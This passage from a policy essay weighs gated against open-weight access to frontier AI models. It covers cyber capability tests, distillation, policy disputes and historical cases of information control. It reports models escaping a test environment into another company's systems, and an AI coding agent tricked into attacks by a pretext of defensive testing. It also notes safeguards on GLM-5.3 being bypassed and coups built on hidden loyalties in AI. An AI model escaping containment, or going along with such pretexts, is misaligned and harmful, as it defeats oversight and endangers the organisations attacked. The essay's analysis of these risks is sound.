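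The public therefore gets nearly all of the model's general ability, and Anthropic reserves certain uses for people it has vetted. Price is a separate barrier, but it has fallen quickly. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The last column of the table gives the cost of a job in which the model reads ten million tokens and writes one million.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Who could use it | Cost of the job |
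|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing participants | $375, once their free credits ran out |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | The public (Fable); selected defenders (Mythos) | $150 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | The public (Fable); approved organisations (Mythos) | $120 |

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause applies to new models, so nobody loses access to Fable 5.2.

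Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explains the thinking behind its recent decisions in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down, and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI.

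Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The main reasons, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. In the same passage, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a company that holds back a model will keep similar abilities from the public for only a few months, unless its competitors do the same.

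### What laboratories use and what the public can use

A laboratory's own staff can use a model before anyone else. Anthropic and many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic announced it in April. The public could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the announcement, and then only with safeguards. Ordinary users therefore get models later and get less out of them on certain topics.

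Testing a model before selling it makes some delay unavoidable. But the pause on general releases could make the delay much longer for the public than for the company, and customers have no set date for access. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

The gap matters most if private models speed up research. If a laboratory's own model makes its research a hypothetical 25% faster, the laboratory does 15 months' work in a year. Its lead over a competitor without such a model grows by three months every year, and the better model it builds next may increase the speed again. The public and the government might know little about this, because they would see only what the laboratory chose to release or describe.

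A model kept inside a laboratory can still cause harm. OpenAI reported such a case in July 2026. It had been testing some of its strongest models with weakened safeguards, and they escaped from a test environment that the company thought was sealed off and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the incident to people's failure to contain the models, and argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how people run them.

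Outsiders have some ways to see or affect what happens inside an AI company. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The June order also barred the company's foreign staff from accessing the two models.

### Who gains power

#### When companies decide

If companies control access, their managers decide who gets the most capable tools for finding software flaws or studying diseases. A rejected applicant usually has nowhere to appeal. The company also learns a lot about what its customers are working on, even if few employees are allowed to look. It earns money by admitting customers but may want to keep its best model from a competitor.

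The security case for company control is that the developer knows the model best, sees how people use it and can act within hours. In September 2025, for example, the company Anthropic detected that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

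The case is evidence both for and against gating. Anthropic's checks did not keep out a capable intelligence operation, but the company could notice the attackers only because they were working through its servers. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no provider would have been watching.

#### When the state decides

Control over access gives a government's officials influence over companies at home and over other countries. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Every other country depends on them to some extent, and in June 2026 even America's allies lost access within hours. Officials could also deny their domestic opponents a powerful tool while still using it themselves. A government that would never do this may be followed by one that would, as happened with German radio in 1933.

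The security argument for state control is still serious. Intelligence agencies may know about threats that no company can see. A government can also bind every developer at once, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. Officials must also answer to courts and voters for bad decisions, at least in a democracy with published rules.

The June order had few of these advantages. It applied to one company, and its secrecy made it hard to hold the officials to account. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could give the state most of the security benefits while making it harder to punish a company for political reasons. It would do less for foreigners, who can't vote for the officials concerned.

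Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that produce frontier models. They think losing access is mostly a future danger, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. The danger will grow if defenders come to rely on frontier AI. A guarantee would help in ordinary times, but the producing country could still break it in a crisis. Downloadable models are the obvious safeguard, since nobody abroad can switch them off.

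## Open-weight AI models

Downloadable models protect people from losing access to AI only if these models can do the same work as closed ones. By late 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best models that companies sold to the public through an API.

### What the weights allow

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers sends nothing to the developer. This lets a hospital use the model on patient records without sharing them, but it also lets a criminal use it without the developer noticing. The model stays the same until its user changes it, whereas a provider can alter or retire a model it hosts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counts privacy and stability among the benefits of open weights. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring,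 filters and bans on particular users only work while the developer controls access.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also adjust them by training the model on new examples. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid, and published the result as R1 1776. The same method can make a model stop refusing to help with a cyberattack. Some companies let customers retrain closed models too, but the companies can inspect the examples first and keep their filters running afterwards.

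Model weights are hard to take back once they have been shared. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for a copy, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but volunteers were soon running the smallest version on laptops. A leak was likely with so many recipients. If a thousand people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking a file, the chance that nobody does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

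### What they still require

The largest open-weight models are far too big for a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, the model needs

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The model's weights fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download them in about 31 hours. Running the model at a useful speed is much harder, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of AI chips. Holding them would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or eight with 192 gigabytes, and the text the model is working on also needs some memory. A server like that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang could afford.

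Everyone else can rent the chips or pay a hosting company to run the model. Several companies may host the same model, so a customer refused by one can try another, as a pamphleteer in Germany could try another printer. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by an American research group, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release.

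### How far behind they are

The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score:

lag = date of measurement − date when a closed model first reached that score.

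The table gives the lag on the day each model's weights came out, where Raschka reports one.

| Model | Developer | Weights published in 2026 | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Late July | 95 days |
| Large 4 | Mistral, France | Late October | Not reported |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1 December | 175 days |

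A model's lag grows by a day every day after its release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo 177.

K3.1 Pro is also cheap. Moonshot launched it on its own API in October at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $30, half of what it would cost with Claude Opus 5.5.

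Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In mid-October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

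Several things explain the difference between three months and six or seven. Epoch made its estimate before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, and about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. On GLM-5.3's release day, the lag would have been nearer five months. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch put the general lag at an average of four months in early 2026, but at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

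How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which probably makes some open-weight models look better than they are.

Raschka's figures also leave out models that the public could not use. Ergo matched Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview nine weeks earlier. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was nearly eight months behind the best model then in existence.

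AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. When AISI compared Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with closed models, the lag was shorter on narrow tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched a closed model released five months before Moonshot published its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

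### Kimi K3 as a hacker

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July, just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of attack.

In one test, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32% by partly completing many of the tasks, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

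In the other test, the model had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

One success in ten attempts is more serious than it sounds, because an attacker can try many targets. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who attacks ten such networks has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting into at least one. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be well above or below 10%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no defenders, it was built with a way through, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

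The testers compared the models' capabilities with the closed models' safeguards switched off, so the closed models could do more in the tests than a customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it may have been more useful to an ordinary criminal than a closed model that scored much higher.

GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. The delay does not seem to have achieved much. Using simple techniques, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but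 others can easily check their finding because anyone can download the model.

### What a few months buy a defender

Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 ends the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April and Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the head start lasted a little under five months.

How much this helped depends on how fast people install repairs. Suppose a repair is ready on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable browsers get it every two weeks. After five months, only about one browser in a thousand is still vulnerable. If the flaw is in factory equipment, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the repair every six months, 56% are still vulnerable after five months. Even a ten-month head start would leave 31% vulnerable. These rates are invented, but many hospitals, factories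 and water companies do update their equipment slowly, so a few months may do little for them.

Repairs can even help attackers for a short time, because open-source projects often publish a repair before users receive it, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This gives software makers a strong reason to shorten the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it.

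Defenders use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July and reached Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help stop them, as The Decoder reported.

So many critical security flaws were reported in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". The surge led Lambert (2026) to reconsider, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, how dangerous open-weight models are. But reports would also surge if defenders were using AI well. Lambert thinks the strain on security teams looks like a sign that the system is working, and expects the number of flaws to take a long time to level off.

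In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made it pointless to restrict closed ones. That was premature, since a month later Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading closed models at hacking. Restricting Mythos Preview seems to have gained a few months, which was useful for software that updates quickly.

### Distillation

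Developers without the best models can narrow the gap by distillation. They send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. They do not need the stronger model's weights, so even a closed model's abilities can spread through its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University retrained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and in a small test people liked the new model's answers about as much as the OpenAI model's.

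The test overstated the model's ability. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that cheap imitations picked up the style of a stronger model's answers much better than its knowledge. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is more effective on a larger scale. Anthropic says distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them.

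Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming reports that Moonshot replied that K3 improved mainly through original changes to the model's design. She Zongming adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This is only weak evidence against distillation, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), and distillation is especially useful in further training.

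The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. American companies filter their models' answers about hacking, so anyone training on those answers would collect few good examples. If this is right, restricting access to an ability slows its spread, even when a rival copies the model's other abilities.

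### The dispute over policy

The short-lived American export rule of January 2025 applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not to models with published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model when people can download an equally powerful one.

Kimi K3 reopened the argument over open-weight models. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of American companies replied with a public statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*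 (2026). They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on other companies' models, so they would profit from plentiful open weights.

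On 27 July, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or the Chinese army. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic has an interest too, because the first two measures would hold back its Chinese competitors.

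The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested, and disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that it necessarily does. He cites biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly but a defence would take years. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in days and close the flaw permanently. Nobody can update people's immune systems that way, so a lag of a few months would help defenders much less against a virus.

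In August the White House showed AI companies its voluntary system for reviewing new models, which it did not plan to publish. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the system covered only closed models. A developer could therefore avoid a review of up to 30 days by releasing a model's weights, a step that nobody can reverse. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Even if they did, a voluntary American system would have little influence over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

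Congress was more worried about American companies using Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on companies that had adopted these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The Record described it in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash, which had signed the July statement. The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

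### Whether Chinese suppliers would take over

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights in the United States would give other countries the lead in open models. China already leads in open models. If the government had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, attackers would still have had K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead of Ergo, and American companies that wanted to avoid Chinese models would have lost their best domestic option.

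Restricting the most advanced American models is different, because if OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model, the lag would disappear immediately, along with whatever time it gives defenders. Neither company does this now, although OpenAI signed the July statement. A rule against it would therefore be little burden today, and would matter only if one of them changed its policy.

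Sudden restrictions on closed models can also send customers to Chinese suppliers. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government's June order. The timing must have been mostly luck, since training a model takes much longer than a day, but Z.ai could offer customers who had lost access a model that the US government could not withdraw.

China may not always allow such exports. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or an API, so foreigners could still use models they could not get copies of. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology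 would stay freely exportable.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as a hedge for countries that have no frontier developer, but think this hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume. The Chinese draft supports their view, because a country that relies on Chinese models in case Washington restricts access to American ones could keep the models it had already downloaded, but might need Beijing's permission to get new ones.

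## What the cases share and where AI differs

The June 2026 order and Beijing's draft export rules follow many earlier attempts to decide who may use an information technology. The table compares the historical cases. Its last column gives a judgement on whether each control delayed political upheaval, provoked it or did neither, and a rating of the evidence. "Good" evidence comes from comparing similar places that differed mainly in access. "Fair" evidence comes from a rougher comparison or direct testimony, and "weak" evidence is little more than the order in which events happened.

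| Case | What the ruler restricted | Outside supply | How long the control held | What followed | Effect on upheaval (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean alphabet | The skill, briefly; its use in government, for much longer | None needed, because the letters were easy to teach | Ban: about two years. Low status: about 450 years | A coup in 1506; peasant revolts in the nineteenth century | Unclear (weak) |
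| Slave literacy in the American South | The skill | Pamphlets from Boston | About 35 years for most of the laws | No revolt as large as Turner's after 1831 | Neither (fair) |
| Ottoman printing in Arabic type | Copying, at least by non-Muslims | Books from Italy, which few people bought | Until 1727, and longer for religious books | Revolts overthrew sultans before and after the first Muslim press | Neither (weak) |
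| Luther's books in Germany | Content and copying | Presses in neighbouring territories | A few years in much of Germany, longer under Catholic princes | Religious schism and war | Neither (fair) |
| The Index in Italy | Content | Protestant presses abroad | Centuries | Italy stayed Catholic | Probably delayed (weak) |
| Press licensing in England | Machines, copying and content | Dutch presses | 157 years, with gaps | Two revolutions under licensing, none after it ended | Unclear (weak) |
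| Radio in Weimar Germany | The channel | None for radio, though the Nazis had newspapers and rallies | Nine years | Hitler took over the system in 1933 | Delayed slightly (good) |
| Western television in East Germany | The channel | West German transmitters | The campaign against aerials soon ended | Viewers liked the regime slightly more, but it fell in 1989 | Neither (good) |
| Jamming and copying in the Soviet bloc | The channel and machines | Foreign radio, smuggled presses | About 40 years | Communist rule collapsed in 1989–91 | Unclear (weak) |
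| American encryption exports | Copies sent abroad | Foreign products, some of them poor | About 50 years | Strong encryption spread worldwide | Neither (fair) |
| China's internet | The channel and content | Foreign sites, through a VPN | More than 20 years so far | The government survived, with brief protests in 2022 | Probably delayed (fair) |
| Egypt's shutdown, 2011 | The channel | Very little | Five days | The president resigned | Unclear (weak) |
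| Nepal's social media ban, 2025 | The channel | TikTok, which stayed online | Less than a week | The prime minister resigned | Provoked (fair) |
| Iran's blackout, 2026 | The channel | Some smuggled Starlink terminals | Most of three weeks | Protests stopped after mass killings | Probably delayed (weak) |

Nepal is the only fairly clear case of a control provoking upheaval, and even there the police shootings probably mattered more than the ban. Four controls seem to have delayed upheaval, but the evidence is good only for Weimar radio, where the delay was slight. The encryption rules count as "neither" because they were never meant to prevent an upheaval, though they did succeed in slowing the spread of encryption.

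Fourteen cases are too few for statistical analysis. Anyone who looks through them for a pattern will find one, whether or not it is real, so the exceptions deserve as much attention as the cases that fit.

### Patterns and exceptions

Controls tend to last longer when people have no other source for what is restricted. The encryption rules held while few foreign companies sold finished products with built-in encryption, whereas East Germany's campaign against aerials failed almost at once. But English licensing lasted a century and a half even though there were Dutch presses across the sea, and people in Istanbul and Beijing could get foreign material but mostly didn't bother. Outside supply seems to weaken a control only when people know about it and want it enough to make an effort to get it.

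Many people want AI models, and supply will grow even if nobody smuggles them. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. If the trend holds, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today will cost about a million in 2031. A restriction on a particular level of ability therefore gets harder to enforce every year.

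Controls also last longer when an industry profits from enforcing them. The Stationers' Company searched for illegal books because the same rules protected its monopoly, and Chinese platforms censor their users behind a firewall that keeps out foreign competitors. American software companies mostly lost sales under the encryption rules, and they had strong support in Congress by the time the government gave way. The Soviet bloc is an exception. It kept its controls for 40 years without private companies to help. Profit can also turn people against a control, as the high price of Cicero's works did in England.

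The terms that ended the June order slightly resemble the English bargain. According to the commerce secretary, quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with officials on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity. The stationers likewise offered to police their own trade in 1586, but they got a monopoly in return, while Anthropic got back the right to sell its own products.

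People resist less when a government gradually makes a service harder to use than when it suddenly cuts off access. China is the best comparison, because the same government tried both. Google's users drifted away as the service slowed down, but the overnight block on Instagram led millions of people to use VPNs. Iran is the main exception. Its government cut off nearly everyone in one evening and survived, because its security forces were willing to shoot. Sudden bans also tend to come during a crisis, which makes the comparison less certain.

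The June order was about as sudden as a withdrawal can be, but people complained rather than protested. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could switch to a slightly weaker model the same day. If a government cut off hospitals and businesses that had come to depend on a model, the reaction might be very different.

The damage from controls is easier to see in learning than in the fate of rulers. Italian scholars published far less after a century of the Index, and Koreans became literate within a few years once a government tried to teach them. Most of the rulers who imposed the controls kept their positions. The contrast is partly due to measurement, because historians can count the books in library catalogues but can't count revolts that never happened or work out what a ruler lost by not knowing what people thought. Controls may also have done little damage to learning in the Ottoman Empire, because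 readers there bought so few of the printed books available to them that an earlier press might have taught them little.

### Whether AI belongs in the table

People often compare AI to the printing press without saying which feature the two have in common. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose a way to test such comparisons by separating three things:

- the site, meaning the human activity that the technology affects, such as looking up information;
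- the governing logic, meaning the principle by which it organises knowledge there;
- the mechanism that puts this principle into practice.

A card catalogue and a search engine have the same site and the same logic, since both point the reader to a source, but their mechanisms differ. A language model has the same site but a different logic, because it produces an answer from statistical patterns in its training text instead of pointing to a source.

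Qadri and colleagues then divide consequences into structural ones, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions do. Any working press made it possible to produce thousands of identical texts, so that consequence was structural. The split in the Church was contingent, because it also required translators and the protection of princes. This fits the case of Venice, which had some of Europe's busiest presses and stayed Catholic.

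The framework was designed for AI's effects on culture, but it is also useful for thinking about access. The press's most important mechanism was cheap, exact copying by people the publisher would never meet. Open weights share that mechanism, so LeCun's comparison with the press works fairly well for them.

The comparison with print works badly for gated models, because every request passes through the provider's computers. Broadcasting is closer because it also relies on a few expensive machines, but a transmitter cannot detect who is listening. AI would need two rows in the table, one for each way of supplying it.

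Much of what people fear about gated access could be changed while keeping access gated, including the lack of any appeal for rejected applicants. Qadri and colleagues accept that people can dispute which problems are inherent to gated access. For example, Anthropic now lets enterprise customers keep their own logs, which suggests that monitoring may not be.

Censorship may also be harder to detect in AI than in print. When a censor cut a passage from the *Decameron*, a reader could find the cut by comparing editions. A language model blends its sources before it answers, so a developer could train it to avoid a subject without leaving an obvious gap. AI also complicates Locke's alternative to licensing, which was to hold a named printer or author responsible. The provider of a gated model can be sued, but someone who downloads a model, retrains it and passes it on may be impossible to trace.

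### Reasons to restrict AI more than earlier technologies

#### Models that act

A pamphlet had an effect only if somebody read it and acted on it. Even the broadcasts that encouraged genocide in Rwanda needed thousands of willing listeners. An AI model can do much of the work itself, as it did for the attackers who used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. Encryption software is the closest historical equivalent, since it also does a job for people who don't understand how it works, but its main use is to protect information.

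In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard replies that models are only mathematical functions and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects them to something. Howard would therefore regulate risky uses of models rather than their development. The law treats most general-purpose tools this way, including computers and pens.

The reply is weaker for models that act for long periods without supervision. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems, the company was only evaluating them. A test is a kind of use, but rules that applied only once a company put a model into a product would have come too late.

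#### Harm that nobody can undo

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation would have spread the secret.

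The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

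The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of users. Suppose one user in a million would cause a catastrophe in a given year if they had the means. With a thousand vetted users, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1% a year. With a million users it is 63%, and with ten million a catastrophe is nearly certain. The threat of punishment does little to reduce these figures, because some of the people who would cause a catastrophe do not care what happens to them.

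One of Bostrom's remedies closely resembles an API. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom also describes a far more drastic system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, but he does not say the world should adopt it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

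In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. We cannot settle the disagreement by looking at past technologies, because nobody would have survived a black ball to record it.

#### Races between developers

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gives a different reason for caution. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race to build very advanced AI becomes closer, and the leader can no longer stop without being overtaken. Suppose a developer needs six months of extra work to make a finished system safe. If a less careful rival is three months behind, the developer must either skip the work or give up the lead. The same problem arises if safety measures make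 the system much slower.

Anthropic's recent delay fits this argument. If its rivals are only a few months behind, as Amodei thinks, the company could wait six weeks without losing its lead, but perhaps not six months.

Bostrom also gives reasons for openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, and it lets outsiders work on safety, where developers may find it especially easy to fool themselves. He therefore favours sharing safety methods and goals, but is more wary of sharing code and scientific results as advanced AI gets closer. A developer could start open and close later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would share the rewards. Bostrom describes OpenAI as having openness built into its brand, though two years after his paper the company was holding back GPT-2.

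### Reasons to fear restriction more

#### Rulers who no longer need people

Many of the rulers in the table depended on people who could refuse to help. James II lost his throne when his officers deserted, and Mubarak lost power after the Egyptian army declined to fight the protesters. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers, officials and other workers with systems that obey the ruler.

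They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody could secretly build a loyalty into systems that an army or government then adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports that Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.35% annually.

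This is the most serious argument against letting a few people control frontier AI, because a successful coup of this kind might be as irreversible as Bostrom's catastrophes. Open weights would only partly solve the problem. They would make exclusive access less likely, but a group with most of the world's chips could still run far more copies than its opponents. Open weights would also do little about a president whose robots obey illegal orders, or a hidden loyalty in software the army already uses. Davidson and colleagues recommend inspecting systems for hidden loyalties and sharing the strongest abilities among several independent bodies. Both could also be done in a gated system.

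#### Control that works too well

A gated AI model is easier to control than almost anything in the table. Romania's police collected one sample a year from each typewriter, while an AI provider can store every request. The Church asked owners of Copernicus's book to correct their copies by hand, and many ignored the request, whereas the June order reached every customer within hours.

Restricting access to AI is useful against criminals, but it is equally useful to a bad government, including one that inherits the system, as Hitler inherited Papen's control of radio.

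#### Howard's case against licensing

Howard argues that licensing would concentrate power until society broke down. No developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee must allow the public only a limited service. People inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study it and use it to build a better one, so their advantage would keep growing. Ambitious people would then try to steal the weights, train their own models, or take control of the company or the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world.

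The English record supports the argument about capture, since the leading stationers helped write the rules and used them against competitors. The cases give less support to Howard's claim that only violence can undo such large differences in power. Parliament let licensing lapse after an argument about trade, and the US government loosened the encryption rules when Congress was about to do so itself. However, the laws against slave literacy did end through war.

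Howard's claim that controls are pointless because people can easily steal weights is also in tension with his claim that controls would create an enormous gap in power. Both could be true if thieves and rich organisations got the weights and law-abiding people did not. But a model that leaks to enough people eventually reaches the public too, as LLaMA did.

So far the gap has stayed small, since anyone can download a model about three months behind the best ones on sale. No government has imposed the strict licensing Howard warns about, so the small gap doesn't refute his argument. But it is a reason to distinguish licensing a handful of the most capable models from licensing all of them.

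#### Barak's case against monopoly

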